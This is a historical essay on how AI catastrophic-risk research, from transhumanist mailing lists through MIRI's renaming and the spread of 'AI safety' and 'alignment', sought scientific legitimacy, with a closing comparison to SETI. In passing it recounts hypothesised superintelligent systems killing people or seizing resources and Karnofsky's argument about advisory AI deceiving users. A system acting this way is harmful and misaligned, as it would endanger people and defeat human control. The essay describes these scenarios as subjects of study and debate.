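# How AI catastrophic risk research sought scientific legitimacy apart from futurism

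## The futurist origins of AI risk research and the problem of scientific legitimacy

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of how AI systems could cause very large harm, including human extinction, and how to prevent it. Philosophers, programmers and enthusiasts began it around 2000, mostly outside universities, on internet mailing lists whose members also discussed life extension, mind uploading and space colonisation. The field emerged from this transhumanist and singularitarian speculation, here called futurism. Many AI scientists who noticed the work took it for science fiction. The organisations behind it then spent two decades trying to have it accepted as a science. They changed their names and vocabulary, took university posts, restated their problems in the terms of machine learning, and sought support from established scientists and official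 assessments. People still dispute whether the field left its futurist beginnings behind, and whether doing so brought it acceptance.

### Transhumanists and singularitarians

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. According to *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005), the biologist Julian Huxley proposed the word in 1957 for the belief that humanity as a whole could transcend itself. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, took part in the organised movement he describes, which emerged decades later and owed a good deal to the internet. Max More and Tom Morrow launched *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992, using "extropy" as a figurative opposite of entropy. In the mid-1990s, many people first encountered transhumanist ideas on the Institute's mailing list.

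In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. That February, in a message titled *Announcement*, Bostrom (1998) told fellow transhumanists that the Association aimed to turn transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline". It would publish a *Journal of Transhumanism* and tell the public about the risks of the new technologies as well as their benefits. Bostrom later said that the founders wanted a more respectable transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that some critics saw in its earlier gatherings. The search for academic standing therefore began among futurists, who first sought it for transhumanism itself.

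This movement was tied to AI by the idea of an intelligence explosion, the hypothesised rapid growth of machine intelligence once machines can improve their own design. The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument in 1965. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed every human in all such activities could design a better machine than people can. That machine could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first machine to surpass humans in this way would be the last invention people ever needed to make. His argument does not specify how long each round of redesign would take or whether the gains would shrink from one round to the next. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly after. He called this the technological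 singularity. Bostrom records that transhumanists disagreed about it and that some expected no sudden break.

Singularitarianism is the belief that smarter-than-human intelligence is coming, can be very good, and should be deliberately brought about. Its chief author was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI who was then about twenty. In *LIST*, the charter of a new mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) named the Extropians list as its parent and stated the common goal as reaching the Singularity "as fast as possible". Membership required approval. He hoped to attract AI researchers and "Internet tycoons", and joked that he would relax the standard of dedication for millionaires. The charter also ruled out some subjects, including ethics and whether a given future was desirable in principle, which members could still discuss on the Extropians list.

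A year later, in *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) changed "Singularitarian" from a label for believers into a label for activists, who think that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and work to create it. Much of the document concerns respectability. Yudkowsky described the Singularity as a natural event that people would bring about with technology, and wrote that anyone who identified it with a religious apocalypse was welcome to do so "as long as you keep quiet about it". Yudkowsky expected that going public would attract cranks, and wanted a definition that would keep them out. In *Re*, Yudkowsky (2000) answered "This is not a cult" to someone who had jokingly suggested on a mailing list that September that the believers call themselves "Eliezerarians".

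### From building superhuman AI to worrying about it

The mailing list most closely tied to the later field was SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", which carried its first message on 6 February 2000. Its subjects included transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risk. On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. These dates come from Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a detailed secondary chronology. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a scholarly history of the field, puts the founding in 2005. That looks like a mistake, because a note on Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* refers to the Institute's creation in July 2000.

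The Singularity Institute began as an effort to build advanced AI rather than as a safety organisation in the present sense. Until 2006, its tax filings listed its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". *The Plan to Singularity* had set 2010 as the target date and added that 2005 would be better. In 2001 the Institute started work on a programming language, Flare, to help build the AI, but it abandoned the project in 2003. From 2007 its stated mission was to develop safe self-modifying AI and to foster a research community around it, and from 2010 the mission included improving humanity's chance of surviving future technology. By 2011 the Institute's *Strategic Plan* described the goal as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society", without specifying who would build it.

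Through most of that decade, the Institute drew its associates and money from futurist circles. Timelines shows that it sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference in 2004 and 2005, and that the investor Peter Thiel matched donations to it up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06.

Bostrom gave the worry an academic form with the concept of existential risk. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which he wrote while at Yale, sorts risks into six types by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). An existential risk is both global and terminal, and its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The paper went through peer review at a journal that had begun as the World Transhumanist Association's *Journal of Transhumanism*.

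The paper's contents show how close the two worlds were. Bostrom ranked the possible causes of sudden extinction in rough order of probability. The first four were deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living, and "badly programmed superintelligence". He conceded that some readers would find the simulation entry frivolous, but wrote that it would be dishonest to omit it until someone refuted the argument. To illustrate the AI risk, he imagined people asking a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine killing the person who asked by turning the solar system into a calculating device. He referred readers to Yudkowsky's online text on "Friendly AI" for further analysis, and thanked Brian Atkins, co-founder of the Singularity Institute, in the acknowledgements. Bostrom later sat on the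 Institute's advisory board, according to a mailing-list post titled *everything-list and the Singularity*.

In the same paper, however, Bostrom distanced his analysis from science fiction. He gave a very small probability to the film plot in which people fight a war against robots with roughly human abilities, and he warned of a "good-story bias" that makes dramatic scenarios seem more likely than dull ones.

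### Why the same people hoped and feared

Both feelings followed from one premise. If a machine can design better than its makers and keep improving, it may soon have the power to determine what happens next, and the outcome then depends on its aims. A machine with good aims might end disease and ageing, while one with carelessly chosen aims might kill everyone in the course of finishing a trivial task.

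Yudkowsky's change of mind shows how hope for superintelligence came to be joined by fear of it. He wrote in the *Principles* that he had once been sure a superintelligent being would also be super-ethical. If so, the quickest route to superhuman AI would also be the kindest, and a mailing list devoted to speed would make sense. Timelines dates his realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003. In the 2001 revision of the *Principles*, his view is still changing. He hopes for endless growth for every human being, but allows that indifferent machines might instead break people up for "spare atoms", and wonders whether the machines might be right to do so.

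Bostrom's definition of existential risk tied the concept more closely to futurism. It counts lost potential as well as lost lives, so humanity would suffer an existential disaster even if it survived forever but never advanced beyond its present level, an outcome he called "technological arrest". Bostrom observed that if a good future must include the people now alive, even a smooth transition to a posthuman world in eighty years would count as a disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead by then. He did not settle whether a good future must include them. He did recommend developing superintelligence early, because it would help against other dangers, especially nanotechnology, and people would have to face its own dangers at some point anyway.

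Futurist estimates of how many people could live in the future gave anyone who accepted them an enormous reason to want advanced technology and an equally large reason to fear a mistake with it. In a 2003 paper that Beard and Torres summarise, Bostrom supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, holds 10¹³ stars and that each could support about 10¹⁰ people, which gives 10²³ biological lives per century. If computers could run simulated minds of equal worth, the figure rises to 10³⁸.

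Bill Joy, a computer scientist, feared much the same technologies as the transhumanists but did not share their hope for them. In *Wired* in 2000, he concluded that people should give up some lines of research. Transhumanists could not easily agree, because they needed the technologies that might destroy humanity in order to improve it. Beard and Torres trace the new field to this dilemma, arguing that those who would not give up the technology needed a discipline for developing it safely.

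### Three waves and the charge of absurdity

Beard and Torres, both existential risk researchers, divide the history of their field into three waves. Torres also co-authored the later "TESCREAL" critique of the field's ideology. They date the first wave from Bostrom's 2002 paper. The wave's motives were transhumanism and a "totalist" utilitarianism, which holds that the best world is the one with the most total well-being, so creating more happy people counts as a gain. Its researchers listed hazards one by one and traced the causal chain from each to catastrophe.

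The second wave grew after 2009 with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Effective altruism did not require belief in transhumanism. Its followers ranked causes by how important, neglected and tractable they were, and many arrived at longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. AI ranked well, and in Beard and Torres's account many chose it because few people worked on it and progress seemed possible, not necessarily because they thought it was the most likely catastrophe. The movement also funded much of the field's growth.

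Researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy shaped the third wave. They ask why societies are vulnerable and exposed to shocks. They also study how several failures might combine, whereas the first wave looked for a single cause. Many reject the goal of maximising future value. The waves overlap, and Beard and Torres warn against reading them as separate camps or as stages that replaced each other.

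They argue that if the field's purpose is to subdue nature, explore the posthuman realm and create something like 10⁴⁶ future people, as in the first wave, most outsiders, including academics, will probably find it "absurd" because they do not share those goals. This does not make the field's claims false, they add, but in practice it left researchers concentrated on a few technological risks and struggling to work with anybody else.

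That is plausible, but Beard and Torres offer it as a conjecture, without a survey of what outsiders thought or why. Outsiders could also reject the forecasts, whatever they thought of the values. A science journalist who interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 objected to the forecasts. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he introduced Yudkowsky as a smart person who believes "preposterous" things, and compared him to a leading geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. The two explanations call for different remedies, because a field can drop values that people reject, or stop mentioning them, but if people reject its predictions, it needs better arguments or events that confirm those predictions.

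### Legitimacy, boundaries and acceptance

Three concepts from the social study of organisations and science help describe what the field lacked. The first is legitimacy, which the sociologist Mark Suchman defined in 1995 as a general perception that an activity is desirable or proper by the norms of the society around it. Legitimacy in this sense depends on how an audience views an activity, so technical merit does not guarantee it. Cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope of later revival, is an example. Bostrom, who is sympathetic to cryonics, reports that its practitioners improved their methods and had several eminent scientists among their members. But two early companies had gone bankrupt and let the bodies thaw, and cryonics kept its reputation as a macabre scam.

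In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary-work" for people's efforts to mark some activities as science and others as not science. Nanotechnology is one example. Eric Drexler, an engineer well known among transhumanists, popularised the subject in 1986 with a vision of "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything. When governments and companies later put billions of dollars into nanotechnology, the researchers they funded distanced themselves from Drexler. The Nobel laureate Richard Smalley declared assemblers impossible, and chemists kept both the funding and the name "nanotechnology". Bostrom thought that nobody had published a technical critique that found a serious flaw in Drexler's reasoning. If he was right, scientists excluded Drexler's ideas from the field before anyone had settled whether they were sound.

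The political scientist David Guston uses the term "boundary organisation" for a body that answers to both scientists and policymakers and turns the work of one into a form the other can use. The Office of Technology Assessment, which served the US Congress from 1972 to 1995, was one. Its staff drew on outside experts, reported to a board of legislators from both parties, and wrote studies that non-specialists could act on.

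Legitimacy is hard to observe directly, so this section looks for signs of it. Academic acceptance means publication in mainstream venues, university posts, research grants, and citation by scientists outside the founding community. Policy acceptance means government bodies, budgets, laws or official statements that treat the risk as real. By these measures, AI risk research had very little legitimacy in mid-2009. Bostrom had a post at Oxford, where he had founded the Future of Humanity Institute. The Singularity Institute was funded by private donations, and the Timelines chronology of its first nine years lists conferences, essays and fundraisers but no dealings with government.

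### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

In 2008 AI researchers examined the futurists' claims themselves. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the chairs. Among them were the prominent researchers Margaret Boden, Thomas Dietterich, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Manuela Veloso. The list does not include Bostrom, Yudkowsky or Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose bestselling book had made the singularity famous.

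After months of discussion by email and telephone, most of the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had debated the safety of recombinant DNA in 1975. The chairs chose Asilomar partly because of that earlier meeting, but they saw limits to the comparison. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own experiments, in a field that was moving fast. The chairs thought AI had progressed gracefully, and its own scientists found the pace somewhat disappointing. Some panellists thought the urgency came from non-experts excited by Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of it.

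The interim report of the *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) records doubt about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity", and large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. One of the panel's three subgroups had taken up these worries, and it wanted scientists to tell people about the "low likelihood" of radical outcomes and explain why researchers felt comfortable. It also wanted them to describe what AI could do for human life and turn attention to problems that people could act on sooner.

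The panel still called for research, some of it close to what the futurists wanted. Members agreed on the value of methods for understanding and verifying how complex computational systems might behave, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some also recommended defining "intelligence explosion" properly and distinguishing its possible forms, to help judge how likely and how dangerous each was. The other two subgroups dealt with nearer-term issues. One proposed work on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning and their uncertainty, and on defences against malicious software that learns. The other considered machines that imitate emotion and liability for the decisions of autonomous systems.

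This was boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, though the chairs did not use the term. The report groups futurists with science-fiction writers and the general public, as people who dwell on radical outcomes and overlook practical ones, and it treats Kurzweil's forecasts and films about rebellious robots as two ends of a single popular tradition. It contrasts these groups with scientists, and presents the scientists' comfort as something the public should learn to share. The panel read earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but did not include the people who held that view and could have defended it. The panel could still have been right and sincere, since scientists who honestly think a claim improbable will also want to keep it apart from their field.

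However, Horvitz and Selman advise scientists to share the grounds for their confidence but give none themselves beyond the remark about slow progress. The two recommendations are also in tension, because scientists were to assure the public that radical outcomes were unlikely while some panelists thought the field still lacked a definition good enough to estimate the likelihood. The reassurance was also missing from the *New York Times* headline about the meeting that July, "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

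According to the chairs, the panel objected to the forecasts. The interim report does not criticize the wish to transcend human biology or to fill the galaxy with people. Beard and Torres's explanation is therefore at best incomplete for this audience, because a futurist who gave up every transhumanist value but still predicted an intelligence explosion would have met the same doubts. The panel did, however, regard the question of how to verify what a complex system will do as proper computer science, regardless of who asked it or why.

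In December 2009, four months after the interim report, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, neither of whom had sat on the panel, published the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard university textbook. According to Timelines, it was the first edition to mention Friendly AI and to cite Yudkowsky.

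## New names, new vocabulary and the separation from the Singularity Summit

When the AAAI panel met, the Singularity Institute's most public activity was the Singularity Summit. The Institute held the first Summit at Stanford University on 13 May 2006 and, according to Timelines, six more between 2007 and 2012. The event regularly drew more than 800 people, according to *Singularity Summit*, an archive page the Institute put up under its later name, MIRI. The speakers included Kurzweil and Drexler, but also the AI researcher Peter Norvig, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the philosopher David Chalmers and Sebastian Thrun, a member of the AAAI panel. The Summit brought the Institute income and contact with established scientists. It also linked the Institute to Kurzweil, whose idea of the singularity rested on curves of accelerating technological change. The Institute used the word to mean an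 intelligence explosion, which could happen whether or not those curves were right.

### Karnofsky's criticism of the Singularity Institute

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky had started in 2009. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the Institute, and Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend donating to it. He thought reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause, but that the Institute's approach, if it had any effect on that risk, would increase it.

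The Institute wanted to develop a theory of "Friendliness" that would let programmers give a superhuman machine a utility function in reasonable harmony with what people want. A utility function is a rule that scores possible outcomes, and the machine tries to get the highest score it can. Karnofsky estimated that even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the theory, switching the machine on would carry a more than 90% chance of disaster, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

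Karnofsky preferred what he called a "tool", such as Google Maps, which calculates the best-scoring route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. An "agent" would make the same calculation and then act on it. He argued that programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the action, so a very advanced AI could give advice without having any reason to deceive people. He complained that the Institute assumed such an AI would be an agent. Commenters answered that people might carry out a tool's complicated plan without understanding it. One, a system administrator, added that he routinely lets reliable tools act on their own. These are reasonable answers, but Karnofsky had complained that the Institute itself had never published one.

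He was also unimpressed by the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements for such large claims. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but after watching both men speak at Summits, he suspected they disagreed with the Institute's specific views. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, without achievements to show for it, and seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts and rationality training. The theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget, also bothered him.

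Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director six months earlier, read a draft of Karnofsky's objections and largely conceded. He replied that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or mistaken in ways that the Institute had not yet explained clearly in writing. In the comments he recalled that when he took the job he phoned the Institute's advisers, and most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Karnofsky's objections concerned the Institute's arguments, endorsements and management, not its name.

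### The sale of the Summit and the new name

Five weeks later, in *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, Muehlhauser (2012) told LessWrong readers about a potential supporter who had sent the Institute's summary of its case to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher apparently saw the word "Singularity", skipped the summary and sent back a critique of Kurzweil's curves, which the summary did not mention. A British friend of Muehlhauser's never used the word when talking about AI risk, because the people he knew thought Kurzweil's version "a bit mental". Muehlhauser offered four alternatives, including "The Center for AI Safety" and "The I.J. Good Institute", and said that a change within the next year was very unlikely.

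The Singularity Institute was already moving its rationality training into a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. On 6 December 2012, Singularity University, an educational organisation in California, announced that it had acquired the Singularity Summit (Singularity University, 2012). The deal also included the "Singularity Institute" brand and web address, so the Institute had to find another name. The brand went to an organisation whose co-founder and chancellor, Ray Kurzweil, was already the person most people associated with the word "singularity".

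In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser described the previous twelve years as largely "movement-building" and declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Most of the money from the sale would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". The Institute had tried out this approach in November by putting four people in a room for a week to work on the mathematics of Friendly AI. They estimated the result was worth one to three papers.

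On 30 January 2013 the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI said in its announcement that it had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University, and had chosen the new one after market research. Researchers had said that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and that a name should be general because an organisation's work can change. MIRI pointed to university departments and independent institutes that had long used general names, such as the Stanford AI Laboratory and the Institute for Advanced Study. It added that the new name suited its shift towards technical research.

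MIRI's new website featured its research and research advisers prominently on the home page. Muehlhauser explained in MIRI's *March Newsletter* that the media director, Michael Anissimov, had left in January because of the Summit's sale and a change in public communications. In April MIRI announced that it would put less effort into outreach and more into mathematics.

The mission, however, was still to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society". Timelines also reproduces the purpose MIRI gave in its tax filings from 2013, which included advising researchers, raising awareness and, "as necessary", building a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane and stable goals. MIRI had dropped the word "singularity" but had not ruled out the project its founders set it up to pursue in 2000.

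### What the new name could and could not change

Many readers assumed that MIRI changed its name to escape an embarrassing association. Muehlhauser's June post, written six months before the sale, supports them, since it said the word "Singularity" might be keeping away many of the people the Institute most wanted to reach. The January announcement was less frank, and its closest hint at this concern was the word "partisan". But the official reasons were also true, because the Institute no longer owned its old name and was turning to research. The embarrassment probably made the Institute more willing to give up the name, and the sale then made a new one necessary.

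In Muehlhauser's anecdote, the AI researcher rejected a claim that the Institute did not make, and a different name could have prevented that. If MIRI's market research was right, a name can also make a job easier to accept, but MIRI did not publish how many researchers it had asked or what the questions were. However, one reader pointed out that "Singularity" attracted clever people who were comfortable with strange ideas, and thought that one of the Institute's own staff had found the Institute through the name.

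A new name will not persuade someone who understands the idea of an intelligence explosion and finds it incredible. In the same discussion, a reader described a prestigious academic who had dismissed the Institute out of hand because of its name. Another reader asked whether the academic would have dismissed it anyway after reading further, since many of its premises seemed more far-fetched than the singularity. The AAAI panel is some evidence for the second reader's view, because its members had read up on the intelligence explosion and still doubted it.

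The organisation also kept its people when it changed its name. Yudkowsky stayed, and the fundraiser that paid for MIRI's work in 2013 had begun on the day of the sale, under the old name and among the old supporters. The December newsletter that announced the turn to research also thanked a volunteer who had discovered the Institute's ideas through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction and who drew on the novels of William Gibson and Isaac Asimov to imagine the future. A sceptic who looked beyond the new name in 2013 would have found much the same organisation, though this does not count against the research. Years later, MIRI went back to blunt public warnings.

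### "Friendly AI" and "AI safety"

The field's vocabulary changed more slowly than MIRI's name, and nobody controlled it. Yudkowsky introduced the term "Friendly AI" and set out the idea at length in *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. The term let people discuss a machine's goals separately from its intelligence, and describe a machine that might kill everyone without malice. Outsiders took "friendly" in its everyday sense. When Muehlhauser asked for new names, several readers advised him against "Friendly", and one expected the public to imagine research on "making androids to be friends with people". The term also assumed that friendliness and intelligence would be separable in practice. Karnofsky doubted this because programmers could judge the intelligence of a product like Siri only by how much it helped its users.

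The University of Louisville's news site, UofL News, credits Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the university, with coining "AI safety" in 2011. It is hard to establish who first used such an ordinary phrase, and the Singularity Institute's official purpose from 2007 to 2009 had included "Safe and Friendly Artificial Intelligence". But Yampolskiy did connect the word "safety" to an established profession. He argued in *Artificial intelligence safety engineering* that trying to make machines take ethical decisions was misguided, and called for "a new science of safety engineering" instead. Safety engineering was already a respected field for other systems, with methods for identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is.

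The underlying problem had not changed. Yampolskiy challenged scientists to build systems that could prove their own safety even while repeatedly improving themselves. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, he and Joshua Fox of the Singularity Institute wanted systems with "human-friendly values".

The term "AI safety" was broad enough to cover self-driving cars as well as human extinction. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who has long worked on extinction risk, thinks people who shared his concerns adopted it around 2015 because its breadth would make those concerns respectable. In his view, this worked well enough that they then needed another term, "existential safety", for what they had originally meant.

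The term "AI safety" is still ambiguous. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish three conceptions of the field. The Safety Conception includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The Catastrophic Conception includes only or mainly research on catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception includes work that applies the methods of safety engineering to AI. They find that researchers often state the broad definition but work with a narrower one. Wikipedia's article, for example, defined AI safety as preventing accidents, misuse and other harms, but then called the field "particularly concerned with existential risks".

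Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the Safety Conception to prevail. They argue that it best explains what typical projects in the field have in common, and that it would reduce more harm, because a field's boundaries influence who gets funding and whom politicians consult. Researchers on bias, privacy and misinformation would then count as AI safety researchers and have a say in policy. Anyone who thinks extinction is likely and neglected will reply that a narrow field concentrates effort where it matters most. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would rather judge each project on its merits than by how it is classified. They do not measure how much harm the broader definition would prevent.

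They observe that their third category, the Engineering Conception, leaves out much theoretical work that does not use engineering methods, including Bostrom's arguments about the goals of superintelligent machines. This is a difficulty for a field seeking respectability, because presenting AI safety more strictly as engineering leaves less room for the arguments that started the field.

### "Value alignment" and "alignment"

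Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook that had cited Yudkowsky in 2009, supplied the next term, "alignment". Bensinger, in *When was the term AI alignment coined*, recalled Russell suggesting it to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly as the name of the problem. That November, Russell wrote about "value alignment" in an essay for Edge, a website where scientists write for the public. He warned that very capable machines with the wrong values could cause "species-ending problems". He also said there was a much more immediate reason for the research, because domestic robots and self-driving cars would need to share many human values. One approach he proposed was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes someone's behavior and infers their goals.

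A scientist could therefore work on value alignment without believing in superintelligence. That year, the LessWrong comment *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem* suggested that MIRI could win support in industry and universities by presenting the problem as its own subfield, "unrelated to the whole 'fate of humanity'-thing". According to the comment, companies with self-modifying software would run into small versions of the problem, and would then only have to imagine it at a larger scale to understand MIRI's concern.

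In *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, another LessWrong discussion, a participant traced how the word "alignment" spread. MIRI's Rob Bensinger picked it up from Russell, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015, and the researcher Paul Christiano was using it by 2016, although he still preferred "AI control" for part of the problem. A newsletter and a web forum with "alignment" in their names followed in 2018. Russell himself moved on to other phrases, such as "provably beneficial AI". The same participant found that two researchers had already used "value alignment" in a paper for a 2002 AAAI meeting, and that the paper had since gathered 18 citations. The phrase caught on only twelve years later, when a well-known scientist and an organised community took it up.

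Even then, most AI researchers ignored it. Krueger writes in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that many of them thought it silly to talk about an AI system having goals until they saw OpenAI's language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, and it did not follow instructions. To get the French for "apple", a user had to type a list of other fruits with their translations and leave the last translation blank for the model to fill in. The model could already translate, but developers had to train it to do so on request, and they called this training alignment. Krueger says that problems he had worked on for years went from "nonsense" to the centre of AI almost overnight. He is a participant with a stake in this account, but if he is right, the word became respectable because companies needed to make their products follow instructions.

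The meaning of "alignment" changed as the term caught on. Krueger writes that it originally meant the problem of building an AI system whose goals matched its user's so closely that the user could safely hand over control. Many researchers now use it to mean getting a language model to follow instructions. Krueger complains that people call a model "aligned" without saying how closely aligned it is or how they know, and that solving the technical problem would not settle whose values the machine should serve. He says all these confusions make the situation look better than it is.

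Krueger has also seen the labels swap reputations. A researcher recently told him that they did alignment and not "that crazy safety stuff", and he thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. This is only one conversation, but it suggests that the stigma is attached to the idea of extinction and passes to whichever word people currently use for it. Two governments have since removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Astronomers who look for alien civilisations now say they are searching for "technosignatures".

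### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

Karnofsky wrote his criticism while GiveWell was setting up a branch called GiveWell Labs to look into less conventional causes. In 2014 the branch took the name Open Philanthropy, and it became one of the main funders of AI safety. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025.

Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives several reasons for dropping the name Open Philanthropy. For most of its history the organisation had worked almost entirely for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and many outsiders thought the two were the same. It now wanted to attract other donors. People also confused it with better-known organisations. "Open" had become less accurate too, because the staff no longer published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, as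 they had in the early years. A naming agency proposed "Coefficient", after the number that multiplies the term beside it in an equation. As with MIRI, the mission did not change.

Neither of the organisation's two announcements supports the idea that this name, too, was meant to shed an association, perhaps with effective altruism or with disputes over AI. Neither includes an admission like Muehlhauser's that the old name was putting people off. In one of them, Coefficient Giving (2025) takes credit for having "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015 onwards, which an organisation trying to hide its interest in the subject would be unlikely to advertise.

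The stated reasons for the name change are also consistent with the organisation's funding, which had begun to depend less on one couple, Tuna and Moskovitz, before the change. The couple had given away more than $4 billion with the organisation's help. Other donors gave over $100 million through it in 2024 and more than twice as much in the first ten months or so of 2025.

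## How SETI survived ridicule by renaming its work and finding private money

Astronomers had the same trouble with terminology as the Singularity Institute, decades before it existed. In the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI, researchers look for signs of technology beyond Earth, mostly artificial radio signals. SETI has had eminent supporters and careful methods for most of its history, but researchers have never found a signal, and many people associate the field with flying saucers.

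The modern search began in 1959, when the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison argued in *Nature* that civilisations could reach one another by radio. Microwaves travel at the speed of light and pass through cosmic dust, and a transmitter that concentrates its power in a narrow band of frequencies can cover great distances with relatively little power. They suggested listening near the frequency at which hydrogen, the most common element, emits. In 1960 the astronomer Frank Drake, who had the same idea independently, spent two months listening to two nearby stars from Green Bank, West Virginia. The one promising pattern he picked up came from a secret military radar.

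For a meeting at Green Bank in 1961, Drake wrote down an equation for N, the number of civilisations in the galaxy that people might detect:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R* is the rate at which stars form, fp the fraction of stars with planets, and ne the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The next three terms are the fractions of such planets on which life appears, becomes intelligent and develops the means to communicate. L is how long a civilisation keeps transmitting. The participants concluded that N might be below a thousand or as high as a billion. Critics later pointed out that scientists had hard data for only one of the seven terms.

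John Billingham, a physician at NASA's Ames Research Center, brought SETI into the agency. In 1971 he helped run Project Cyclops, a design study for an array of up to 1,000 radio dishes, each 100 metres across, at a cost of $6–10 billion. NASA could have built the array in stages and searched after each one, so a first detection might have cost only a few million dollars. But the report included a striking picture of the complete array, and Billingham recalls in NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015) that many readers saw the picture and the price and assumed the search needed the whole array.

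Billingham's group received its first $140,000 in 1974. Most scientists still did not consider the subject respectable research, so he organised workshops with established figures, including the Nobel laureates Charles Townes and Joshua Lederberg. At a workshop in December 1975, participants changed the name from "communication with extraterrestrial intelligence" to "search for extraterrestrial intelligence" because they planned only to listen.

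### The Golden Fleece and the budget ban

In February 1978, Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin gave NASA's plan for SETI his "Golden Fleece", a monthly award for government spending he thought wasteful. CAFE's *We Have Looked in the Haystack Very Little* quotes his argument that the public was fascinated by *Star Wars* and *Close Encounters of the Third Kind*, and that NASA was "trying to ride the enthusiasm" into a programme costing millions. NASA wanted $2 million for the first year and $15 million over seven years, according to Proxmire's account, posted online by NAAPO, the group behind Ohio State University's "Big Ear" telescope. Cosmic Search, a magazine for SETI enthusiasts, put the yearly cost at about 1/3000 of NASA's budget. Proxmire sat on the committee that approved NASA's budget, and Congress removed the money a few months after the award.

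This is an early case of what people in the field call the giggle factor, the ridicule that makes scientists and funders avoid a subject whatever its merits. Veggeberg's *NASA Search For Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future* reports that congressional staff used the phrase in 1992 and said representatives could easily get their names in print by linking SETI with little green men. Politicians could make the joke without risking votes because hardly any voters' jobs depended on the programme.

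NASA responded by continuing the work without calling it SETI. The writer Robert Sheaffer used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the agency's SETI plan of August 1980, which set out $50.9 million in spending over ten years. According to Reason's *NASA Flimflams Congress*, NASA was paying for the work from a budget line called "exobiology", and congressional overseers did not know the programme existed. When one of the magazine's editors telephoned NASA's head of exobiology, whom the plan listed as its program scientist, he told her there was "no SETI project". Sheaffer thought the science was defensible but objected to the secrecy, which was a more serious charge than Proxmire's.

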